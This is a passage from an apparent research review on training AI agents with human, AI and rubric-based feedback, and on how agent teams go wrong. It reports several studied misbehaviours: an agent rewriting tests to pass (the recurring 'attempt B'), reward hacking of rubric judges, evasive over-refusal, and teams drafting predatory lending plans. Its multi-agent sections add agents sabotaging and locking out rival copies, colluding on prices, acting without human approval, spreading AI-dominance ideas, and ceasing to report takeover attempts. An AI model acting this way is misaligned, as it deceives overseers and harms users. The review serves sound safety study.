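Bai and colleagues compared their constitutional assistants, which learnt harmlessness from AI labels, with one that learnt it from human comparisons. Crowdworkers chatted with pairs of models and picked the better reply to each message, over 18,000 times in all.

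At a given level of helpfulness, the constitutional assistants were less harmful than the assistant trained on human labels. After the first stage of training, critique and revision, the model was still more harmful than that assistant. Reinforcement learning on the AI comparisons then made it the less harmful of the two.

The two kinds of assistant also refused differently. The human-labelled one often answered sensitive questions with a stock reply such as "I can't answer that", and could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. The constitutional one was almost never evasive and explained its objections instead. Bai and colleagues attributed the evasiveness to the earlier labelling, in which crowdworkers had rewarded it. A labeller asked only which reply is more harmless has good reason to pick one that says nothing.

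For the final test, the team changed the instructions and told graders to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The assistant trained on human labels was therefore graded by a different standard from the one it was trained on, while the team had developed the constitutional assistant with the explicit aim of making it less evasive. The result can't show that a model judges harm better than people do, because new human labels collected under the new instructions might have closed the gap. The team also had a measure that is less sensitive to this problem, a model that predicted how harmful people would find a conversation on a scale from 0 to 4. On that scale, both kinds of assistant became less harmful as training went on.

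The experiment is better evidence of how easily developers can change a written standard. Removing the evasiveness from the human signal would have required new labels. When the constitutional assistants were too harsh or accusing, the team rewrote some principles to discourage this, and the replies seemed to improve. The number of principles had little effect on harmlessness.

*Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) later used a single principle as broad as "best for humanity". The judge, a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters, first wrote its own answer, then criticised the candidates using that answer as a reference, and then chose between them. Models trained on its choices did markedly better on benchmarks. But because the judge's own answer is part of the standard, a judge with the same blind spot as the agent would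 compare the agent's answers with a flawed reference.

### AI feedback head to head with human feedback

Lee and colleagues ran the more controlled comparison. They trained two copies of the smallest PaLM 2 model on the same pairs of answers, one using the original human labels and the other using labels from the largest PaLM 2. People then graded the trained models' answers.

| What people judged | Starting model | Human feedback | AI feedback |
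|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: replies rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

When people compared the two trained models directly, they preferred the one trained on AI feedback 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue, which is a tie given the sample sizes.

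Human and AI feedback differed only on harmlessness, where AI feedback did better. Evasiveness can't explain this gap, because graders marked each reply as harmless or harmful, and a bare refusal would have counted as harmless. But the human labels came from the same Anthropic project that had supplied Bai and colleagues with theirs, so both experiments that found AI feedback better on harmlessness compared it with much the same human labels.

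On summaries, the large PaLM 2's labels matched the human labels 78% of the time. Lee and colleagues compared this with the 73–77% rate at which people had agreed with each other, but the comparison favours the model because they measured its agreement only on pairs where the human labeller was confident.

Training on less accurate AI labels gave only slightly worse results. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people on only 62.7% of summaries, yet people preferred the model trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the large model supplied the labels. This may be because random errors partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. However, in a further test of two models that differed only in how well their AI labels matched human ones, the model with the better labels won significantly more often.

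The experiment also included a small test of written standards. Replacing the bare question about which answer was better with detailed but general rating instructions hardly changed how often the labeller agreed with people. Agreement rose from 76.1% to 77.4% on summaries and from 69.4% to 70.1% on harmlessness, but fell from 67.8% to 67.6% on helpfulness.

Two details limit the parity between human and AI feedback. First, both signals made answers longer, and people may favour long answers. After a correction for length, both trained models still beat the starting model, but on a fourth dataset neither signal produced a meaningful gain. Second, Lee's tie comes from a format in which people and the model each picked one of two answers, and it may depend on that format. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that scoring two answers separately and ranking them against each other gave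 conflicting results in 60% of comparisons, for people and AI alike. The choice between these formats also strongly affected how trained models fared in evaluation.

### Does AI feedback only pass on a stronger model's skill?

In early open-source recipes for AI feedback, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote example answers for a new model to imitate, and the stronger GPT-4 then judged the new model's own answers. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether GPT-4's judgments helped only because GPT-3.5's examples were poor.

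They took several open models, among them Llama, Mistral and Yi, and trained each on conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot prompts. In the feedback version, a model imitated example answers for 10% of the prompts and learnt from GPT-4's comparisons on the rest. The comparisons went in through direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that skips the reward model. DPO treats the quantity

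β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

as the score of an answer y. That is, it scores an answer by how much more likely training has made it, and adjusts the model until these scores fit the judge's choices under the Bradley–Terry formula. GPT-4 also did the final grading, comparing each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

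When a model was first trained on examples written by GPT-3.5, AI feedback could then raise its win rate by more than 10 percentage points. But training only on GPT-4's answers, without feedback, matched or beat this two-step method on every base model. When GPT-4 had written the examples, its feedback added little or nothing. The results were similar when Claude both wrote the examples and gave the feedback. This is striking because the set-up favoured feedback, as the same model with the same prompt judged answers in training and graded the final results.

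Sharma and colleagues explain the result with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers typically rank around the 80th percentile, and the student's around the 40th. Feedback can only favour answers that the student gives, so the student learns less from half a million comparisons between mediocre answers than from the same number of good examples. The base model also mattered. Llama 7B reached a win rate of only about 45% when it learnt from comparisons of its own answers, and 48% with comparisons of answers from Mistral, a stronger model.

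AI feedback can do more than transfer skill from a better model. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs on helpful dialogue, the model that scored the answers was the same one that training started from, and people still preferred the trained model to the starting model 66% of the time. A laboratory that trains the strongest model available also has no better model to imitate. Sharma and colleagues limited their conclusion to AI feedback. For human feedback, comparisons make better use of people's time, because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an excellent one.

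### Rubrics as rewards

Newer work often breaks the judgement into parts. A rubric lists criteria for one task and gives each a weight. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

r(x, y) = Σ w_j · c_j / Σ w_j

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise.

For the login program, a rubric might give 1.0 point for rejecting wrong passwords, 0.7 for passing all tests, 0.3 for a clear report and 0.9 for leaving the tests alone. The honest attempt A, in which one test still fails, earns 2.2 of 2.9 points, or 0.76. Attempt B, which rewrote the test and did not fix the program, earns 1.0 of 2.9, or 0.34. If the judge relies on B's clean report and credits it with rejecting wrong passwords, B's score rises to 0.69. If the rubric also omits "leaves the tests alone", B scores a perfect 1.0 and A scores 0.65.

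In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such checklists beat a plain score from an AI judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In their most informative comparison, they trained on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and tested the trained models on 1,000 others.

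| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| AI score from 1 to 10, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, drawn from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to directly testing principle-based feedback against AI feedback without a standard, and the rubrics did better. The best rubric beat the plain score by 12 points, but showing the judge a good reference answer was enough to gain 7.8 of them. Gunjal and colleagues call even their weakest rubric significantly better than a score with a reference answer, though the two are only 0.3 points apart in the table.

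Models given a reference answer wrote rubrics about as well as people did. Rubrics written for the task worked better than a fixed list of generic criteria, and a short constitution is more like the generic list. A developer whose large agent population handles thousands of different tasks would therefore need thousands of rubrics, and a source of good answers to base them on.

In larger runs, with about 20,000 prompts each for medicine and science, rubrics achieved relative gains over the plain score of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond gain is more trustworthy because GPT-4o-mini again used rubrics to do the final grading on HealthBench. None of the runs had a human-feedback baseline.

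### When the model learns to please the rubric

A year later, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) reported a stricter test by a team that included three of the same researchers. They trained a related model of the same size on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. They then compared the judges' verdicts with those of a panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). On answers from before training, GPT-4o-mini matched the panel's majority on 76–83% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%.

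The team looked at the criteria that the judge had newly begun to mark the model as meeting, and counted how many of these new credits all three panel members rejected. With the weaker judge, the panel rejected 39% of new credits on medical questions early in training and 65% late in training. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% in both fields and showed no upward trend. As theory predicts, training against the weaker judge found and exploited that judge's mistakes. The problem was not visible in the weaker judge's own scores, which kept rising.

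The gains were still partly real. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weaker judge improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge kept improving to the end. A developer could therefore benefit from a weaker judge by stopping training early, but would need a way to tell when to stop.

The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size: accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, crediting an answer with something it only implied, and accepting an answer that only addressed the right general topic. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, in almost the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the pattern comes from rubric checking itself and not from one model's particular weaknesses. They may be right, but OpenAI built both judges, so a judge from another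 company would be a better test.

Using a stronger judge did not help with qualities the rubrics left out. The panel compared medical answers from the model trained with the stronger judge against those from the original model. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall.

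The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% for avoiding something. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong. No doctor decided which of the panel's two verdicts was right, but the drop in factual correctness is hard to attribute to taste.

Adding more prohibitions may not easily solve the problem. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria about pitfalls from their rubrics, the score stayed at 37.2%, and they suspect that models are poor at predicting what will go wrong. This could be the more serious gap for agents, because a rubric can list the features that a login screen needs but can hardly list every way an agent might break something else while adding them.

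Training on rubric scores doesn't always produce bloated answers. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small run on about 322 instruction-following prompts with expert-curated criteria. The average rubric score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell again, while answers to the test prompts became a third shorter. A second judge gave results in the same direction, but they don't settle whether the gain depended on the first judge, because the team also generated new answers for the second one.

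### Teaching the standard to the model

Normally, only the judge is given the rubric, not the model being trained. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI described in December 2024, teaches the model the text itself. A model first answers prompts that include the relevant safety rules and reasons about how they apply. The developers then remove the rules from the prompts and train a model to produce the same reasoning from memory. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a judge with access to the rules scores the answers. OpenAI compared the resulting o1 models with others such as GPT-4o, but those differ from o1 in far more than their safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the signal.

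Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also goes beyond the 16 principles of 2022. It gives reasons as well as rules, and Claude uses it to write training conversations and to rank possible answers. If the same text guides both an agent and the model that judges it, a gap in the text will affect both.

Mahmoud and colleagues devised a measure of how far a model has absorbed a standard. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, drew ten answers for each question, and asked how probable the same model would find those answers without the rubric:

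Δ = average of [ log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric ]

The log-probabilities are per token (a small chunk of text that models process), so long answers don't count for more. The closer Δ is to zero, the more similarly the model behaves with and without the rubric. In all four main runs, Δ had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 training steps of them. Δ needs no outside judge, so a developer with a cheap judge could use it to decide when to stop training. However, a model that has fully absorbed a bad rubric would also score well on Δ.

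Developers can also change who writes the principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI should follow and trained a model on the resulting rules. This model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and was about as helpful. In Coyne's terms, the public has some authority over the standard, but the judge applying it is still a model. Other researchers have had models infer a short list of principles from existing human comparisons. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reward model to write new principles for each prompt before scoring the answers.

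### Mixing people, models and tests

A simple mixture of human and AI labels may add nothing, even though combining them is an obvious response to the expense of people and the bias of models. Lee and colleagues trained on both together and found no improvement over human labels alone, but they thought other set-ups might do better.

The statistical review mentioned at the start describes a more careful approach, which combines many biased AI labels with a few good human ones. The simplest version corrects an average. Suppose an AI judge approves 90% of 10,000 code changes. An engineer reads a random 200 of them and approves 80%, while the AI judge approved 92% of the same 200. The judge's approval rate was 12 points too high on that sample, so the corrected estimate for all the changes is 90 − 12 = 78%. This doesn't show which of the unread changes are bad.

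Automatic tests can also be part of the mixture. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues used checkable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, which worked better than either signal alone. In another experiment it describes, Yuan and colleagues used rubrics to penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning that a check of the final answer would have missed. Developers could train a coding agent with both kinds of reward, using tests to check whether the program runs and a rubric to assess the steps the agent took.

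Another option is to use human labels only where they are needed and AI labels for the rest. In 2024, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained a model to predict which comparisons would benefit most from a human label. Reward models trained on the resulting mix did better than those trained on human or AI labels alone.

An agent can also learn to make this choice itself. Sarkar (2026) built a test around British financial regulation in *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI*. The agent can look up rules, cite them, answer a question or pass it to a qualified person. Its reward combines automatic checks, such as whether a cited rule exists, with an AI judge's score against 16 principles. Each task is also labelled with whether the agent should have passed it on.

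Sarkar trained a three-billion-parameter model in two nearly identical pilots and tested it on the same eight tasks. Before training, the model handed over to a person all of the cases that needed one in the first pilot and half of them in the second. Training on better answers then appeared to halve that share in the first pilot and double it in the second. Only about two of the eight tasks needed a person, so each change amounts to a single task. Sarkar concludes that pilots this small can't show whether the training helped.

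A fixed rule that blocks any answer without a citation did better on a separate set of 12 tasks with a crude, untrained agent. Together with rules that sent some questions to a person, it cut unsafe actions from four to one. The same safeguards never took effect in the two training pilots. The trained model always cited something, which was all the main rule required.

### From single answers to agents at work

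None of these experiments trains the same agent on human, AI and principle-based feedback and compares the results on long tasks. Sarkar's pilots come closest, but they are very small and use short tasks. Gunjal and colleagues left tool use and other agent tasks for future work.

Results from short answers may not carry over to long tasks. Someone comparing two summaries can read both in full, but two eight-hour attempts at a program may differ in thousands of places. A single verdict on each attempt gives little idea which steps were good. Lee and colleagues left open the question of how AI feedback could assign credit to the parts of an answer. A judge of long work will also tend to rely on the agent's own report, where attempt B looks best.

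The choice of final grader also limits the results. People graded the main comparisons in the studies by Ouyang, Bai and Lee, but in those by Sharma and Gunjal, the model that supplied the feedback also graded the outcome. A model that had learnt to exploit its judge's weaknesses would therefore have looked as if it had improved. Mahmoud's panel of outside models reduces this problem, but its members may share weaknesses with the judges they check. Few of the experiments repeat a training run. Mahmoud and colleagues lacked the computing power to repeat theirs, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences.

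For a large population, an average score also hides the failures that matter most. Suppose a trained model fails badly on a kind of task that makes up one in 5,000. A test with 805 prompts, like the one Sharma and colleagues used, has an 85% chance of containing no such task. Ten thousand agents that each do one task a day would together encounter it about twice a day, and every copy would fail in the same way. This model could have a win rate of 71%, but so could one whose mistakes are scattered and mild.

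Each of these experiments also tested its model alone, without letting trained copies work together, read each other's messages or approve each other's changes.

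## Whether training that works on one agent holds for a group

A developer can test whether a model's good behaviour holds in a group by giving the model the same job twice, once alone and once as a team. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, using 12 tasks in which the most profitable option harms someone.

Ten of the tasks were requests to a consultancy, each based on conduct that a US federal agency had taken action against. In the team version, agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern emailed each other, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. In the solo version, one agent received the same request and a list of the roles, and had to simulate a discussion among those roles before answering.

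The other two tasks were software projects. A project manager agent divided the work among coding agents, which had to get each other's approval for their changes. One team built a news recommender, using data in which false articles tended to attract more views. The other built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

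In the loan task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25%. It mentioned that its most profitable customers included poorer households and some minority communities, who often refinance or pay late fees. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target these customers and proposed programmes to improve their finances. A team of agents running on the same model proposed looking for customers in postcodes with household incomes below $45,000, steering them into 18-month refinancing cycles, and keeping records to defend the plan against regulators. Shen and colleagues report that, on scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

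On average across the tasks, teams did better on business and worse on ethics, which here means adherence to Claude's constitution. Seven AI judges from different providers graded the consultancy proposals with a rubric adapted from that constitution. The software scores came from running the finished programs on new data.

Refusals explained about a fifth of the ethics gap between lone agents and groups on the consultancy tasks, because lone agents refused more often and a refusal gets the top ethics score. Excluding refusals reduced the gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing which system had written them also preferred the lone agent's ethics, by 0.72 to 0.38. Only one crowdworker rated each proposal, so it is unclear how much human raters would agree.

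### How a team loses sight of a rule

Shen and colleagues found two causes in the transcripts. First, when a manager splits a task, the descriptions of the parts tend to leave out the ethical constraint. An agent asked to forecast revenue treats the task as a forecasting problem, and no agent keeps track of whether the whole plan is acceptable. Second, when some agents with broader roles objected by email, their colleagues ignored them and then left them off later emails.

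The news recommender shows how a rule can get lost between two files. In one run, the lone agent ranked articles by

score = engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk)

which pushes doubtful articles down. In the team's run, one agent wrote documentation that gave reducing misinformation as a goal, while another wrote the ranking code:

score = 0.7 × misinformation + 0.3 × confidence

Under this formula, an article that is certainly false scores 1.0 and one that is certainly true scores 0.3. False articles made up 88% of the team's top 50, compared with 20% of the lone agent's. This looks more like a bug than a decision to put profit first, but readers of the news site would see the same false articles either way.

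The teams had reviewers, but they generally ran the existing tests and approved the work. In another run, an agent asked for approval of a strategy that maximised misinformation, and the reviewer agreed, although the reviewer had built a more balanced ranking itself. Shen and colleagues also report that simple review steps failed to close the gap, but they give no figures.

### What made the gap smaller

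The choice of model mattered most. The table shows the team's ethics score minus the lone agent's for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 is the later model, and Anthropic had tested it specifically for safety as an agent.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten tasks) | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |

The gap between the model alone and in a team nearly vanished on two kinds of task. On news recommendation, Opus 4.5 was more careful than Opus 4.1 by the same amount alone and in a team, so the gap didn't change. Better training of the single model can evidently carry over to a team, but a developer can't count on it. Neither model is current, and newer ones may do better.

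OpenAI's GPT-4.1 adhered less to Claude's constitution even when it worked alone, so its teams had little room to do worse. When graded against OpenAI's own published specification, GPT-4.1 teams did worse than lone agents in only some scenarios. We can learn little from GPT-5-mini's results, because its agents often failed to format their emails correctly.

Shen and colleagues randomly generated 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents and various chains of command. The shape of the organisation made little difference to ethics scores, which depended mainly on how many agents were told to ignore ethics. In the software tasks, lone agents running Opus 4.1 scored about 0.95 for ethics, while teams of two, four or eight scored between 0.75 and 0.85.

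These tasks were designed to tempt agents, so they don't measure how often ordinary teams go wrong. They do show a weakness in applying a principle-based signal to each agent's output separately. For example, a judge with a constitution would find nothing wrong with the web-search intern's table of household incomes by postcode, or with the revenue forecast that another agent bases on it. Every agent could pass, and training on those verdicts would not change the plan.

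The written standard was adequate, since AI judges using it marked the finished proposals down, which they could do because they read each proposal in full. A developer who wants principle-based feedback to work on a team should therefore show the judge the assembled work and the original request. For the recommender, the judge would also have to compare the documentation with the ranking code. Repeating the ethical constraint in every sub-task might help too, and would be easy to test.

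### Groups that ignore what one member knows

Teams can also lose information when no ethical rule is at stake. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. Facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, while groups on the other Claude models were right only 17–36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

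A reviewer is in much the same position if it is the only one to notice that attempt B altered a test. It has to realise that this fact is decisive, and then persuade the other reviewers, who have all read "all tests pass".

In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, without knowing about the others. They soon took each other for saboteurs. They disabled accounts, disguised their own code as a rival's and wrote scripts that kept killing the others' programs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, sometimes after locking the others out.

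As in Anthropic's job-queue experiment, each agent's instruction was harmless. Even the runs that ended peacefully are hard to grade. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a speed contest between the languages, and the losers abandoned their users' jobs. Whether that was right depends on what the people who gave all three instructions wanted.

Anthropic also had three to eight agents compete as sellers with identical costs. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Removing the channel did not restore competition, because the agents watched a public list and matched each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic concludes that making agents intelligent or aligning them individually does not automatically produce good coordination. The results for Mythos 5 suggest that newer models can still do much better on some of these tests.

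### Accepting correction alone but not together

A developer may also want to know whether agents will let a person stop them. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that two agents that each accept correction when alone can refuse it when together.

They start from an earlier model with one agent, which can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. The agent doesn't know how much the action is worth to the person. It believes that the value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If it waits, the person sees the true value and usually decides correctly, but makes mistakes at a rate that grows with a number β. Waiting therefore protects against harmful actions and risks losing good ones. The agent prefers to wait, or is at least indifferent, if

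|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

When σ and β both equal 1, the agent waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside that range, it is confident enough to act or switch off without asking.

Suppose two agents each expect their own action to be worth 0.4. Alone, each waits. But if the two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values, as two halves of a program might be, then an agent that expects the other to act values its own action at 0.55 and acts without asking. The same is true of the other agent, so both act, and neither would gain by going back to waiting. The agents don't have to disagree for this to happen, so it could happen with copies of one model.

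In Agrawal and colleagues' main example, the two agents disagree. Each has an advertising campaign that it thinks is good, and expects the other's to lose money. If either agent waits, the manager might run only the other's campaign, so both launch their own without asking.

None of this happens when the values of actions simply add up. Agents that wait individually then also wait as a group, however many there are. A developer could therefore try to keep tasks independent, though coding agents usually build on each other's work. The simple model assumes that agents choose simultaneously and can't talk to each other, and language models may not weigh their options this way at all. Still, it shows that agents that each pass a shutdown test individually aren't guaranteed to pass it as a group.

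### Whether bad behaviour spreads

A group would be harder still to supervise if one badly behaved agent could convert the rest. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to make this happen in *Mind Viruses*. They put six agents on a coding project and gave one a message designed to spread an idea. An automated search had improved the message over many rounds. An AI judge then read the other agents' memory files to see which had adopted the idea.

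A call to protect whales spread quite well among agents. A call for AI to dominate people spread among agents on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. In one run, converted Gemini agents dropped their coding work, planted scripts to preserve the idea and discussed purging colleagues who resisted. A brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited, and their evidence supports that.

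In a large population, though, an idea may spread even if its conversion rate is low. If an agent that holds the idea converts each agent it meets with probability p, the idea tends to spread exponentially once agents meet more than 1/p others. At 5% that means 20 meetings, which is not many for an agent that works for days. Papadopoulos and colleagues also passed messages along chains of agents, wiping the agents' working memory between meetings. Ideas often became milder along the way. For example, a call for American dominance ended up as concern for the computer's operating system.

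Other experiments suggest the remedies are less reliable. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), agents passed on bad goals through stored memories in 71% of runs, and an AI auditor cut this only to 34%. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that agents drifted towards antisocial behaviour in group games, and that repeating their original instructions often made this worse. A warning may work better because it names the danger, but someone has to anticipate the danger to write the warning.

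### Rewarding the group's result

If the problem comes from how the agents' work combines, a developer could judge the group's result and train on that judgement. People could provide it, since they would need to give only one verdict on a finished operating system, for example, instead of thousands on its parts. But someone would then have to solve the credit-assignment problem, which is working out which of the agents' actions made the result good or bad.

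The simplest way to train a team is to give every agent the team's score. If that score is the sum of n independent contributions with equal variance, each contribution has a correlation of 1/√n with the score, or 0.33 in a team of nine and 0.03 in a team of a thousand. Training would then need roughly n times as many runs to identify one agent's good work as it would with individual scores. Kimi K2.5's developers avoided this problem by training the lead agent but not the subagents.

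*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) showed that a shared score can work for small teams. The researchers trained a lead agent and up to eight specialists, all using the same weights, and gave every action the same credit for the team's result. The average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The share of runs in which agents reviewed each other also rose, from 40% to 67% by the end of training.

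The agents continued to refuse harmful requests almost without exception. But they became less likely to tell human overseers about an attempted takeover or a cyberattack, and this decline persisted. In a third scenario, about whistleblowing, reporting fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because the team's score never rewarded it, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, feedback on results can strengthen the checks inside a team while weakening the reporting that human overseers rely on.

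An agent may also have little reason to check a colleague's work if it bears the cost alone. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tests an idea from the economist Bengt Holmström. Suppose a check costs an agent κ, adds ΔY to the team's output, and earns the agent a share α of that gain. Then:

worth doing for the team: ΔY > κ

worth doing for the agent: α · ΔY > κ

In the game, an agent could earn 0.35 by answering its own question, or give that up and pay a fee to uncover a hazard in a colleague's task. With a fee of 0.10, the agent earned more by checking only if it received more than 45% of the team's reward. Across a range of fees, GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when its share was slightly below the break-even point and always checked when it was slightly above it. Claude Fable 5 checked in 98% of the cases where doing so reduced its earnings, and Opus 4.8 in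 46%.

Malenfant then used an automatic method to rewrite the agents' instructions in whatever way raised the game's score. With the model Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22% to 100%, while checks fell from 51% to 0.3%. The rewritten instructions relied on the hazard always being in the option that looked best. When Malenfant broke that link, success fell to 12.5%, and when the hazard moved to the worst-looking option, success fell to zero. A developer who watched only the team's results would have missed the drop in checking.

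The alternative is to estimate what each agent contributed. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes a method that returns a team to a saved point, substitutes a different action and reruns it to see how the result changes. The Shapley value, an agent's average contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled, may be the fairest known division. If an author alone would earn 0.6, a reviewer alone nothing and the two together 1.0, the author gets 0.8 and the reviewer 0.2. Ten agents form 1,024 possible subteams, so developers have to sample them.

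In *COSAC* (2026), a team of four small models rewarded for agreeing on the right answer reached a final score of 0.910 with individual credit and 0.838 with a shared score. The test used only ten science questions, and the shared score led to a better result with one of the other rewards.

Credit is especially hard to assign to reviewers. If 99 of 100 changes are sound, a rerun without the reviewer gives the same result for those 99, so the reviewer can earn credit only on the unsound one. If reading changes also lowers its reward, training on a small sample of runs could teach it to approve everything.

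A less demanding option is to have an AI judge read the team's whole history and decide who contributed what, as the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes. But Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that rewarding agents for apparent contribution encourages them to claim credit falsely and to hide work so that others can't take credit for it. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports an attempt to correct "lazy" agents, which returned nothing or copied their partner, by having a reward model score every turn. Training collapsed after about 30 steps, apparently because the agents had learnt to exploit the reward model.

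## How accurate and how biased human, AI and principle-based judges are

A training signal or code review is only as good as the judge that produces it. Researchers can test a judge without training anything on its verdicts, by giving it work of known quality and counting its mistakes. With human judges, they often have no better answer to compare against, so they measure how often two people agree. Agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy because two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, as when both believe a false report that all tests pass.

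### People reading agents' work

How often people agree depends on what they are judging. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had nine graduate students review 931 recordings of agents operating phone apps and mark each as a success or a failure. On average, two students agreed 88.4% of the time. InstructGPT's labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, probably because deciding which of two answers reads better depends more on taste than deciding whether an agent completed a task.

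People agree much less about where a long run went wrong. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 recorded steps, from agents that wrote code, planned trips or used websites. Twenty-two computer science students looked for the earliest step that introduced a decisive error no agent later repaired. In one run, an agent recorded nightly room prices as the total for two nights. A later check corrected a different part of the budget but left this mistake uncorrected.

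When two students read the same run, they blamed the same step 40.3% of the time and the same agent role 66.1%. In 38.1% of pairs, the steps they chose were more than 20 steps apart. People are therefore an unreliable source of the step-by-step credit needed for training on long runs.

Conversations between agents are also hard to judge. For *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), annotators read such conversations and answered yes-or-no questions about how one agent had influenced the other. Two annotators gave the same answer 68% of the time, but some of those matches would occur by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

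κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and here it was 0.27. When the annotators instead checked whether an automated scorer's findings were correct, they agreed 76% of the time, but κ fell to 0.14. Those two figures imply that the annotators would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance. Chance agreement is this high because people who accept most findings will usually agree with each other, whatever they have read.

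Each of these transcripts took 10 to 40 minutes to review. The annotators for *Counsel* (2026), who checked errors that AI judges had flagged in agents' work, needed about 20 minutes per run on one benchmark and 30 on another that involved code. At half an hour each, one person can check 16 runs in an eight-hour day. Neither agreement figures nor a screening test that morning would show whether the person read the last run as carefully as the first.

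Researchers know more about how projects respond to code reviews than about whether the reviewers are right. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, found that projects adopted 56.5% of code suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI agents. Developers evidently found the human suggestions more useful, though they may have ignored some good suggestions and adopted some bad ones. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests had no recorded review, although a maintainer may have read some of them without commenting.

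### Opinions made up on the spot

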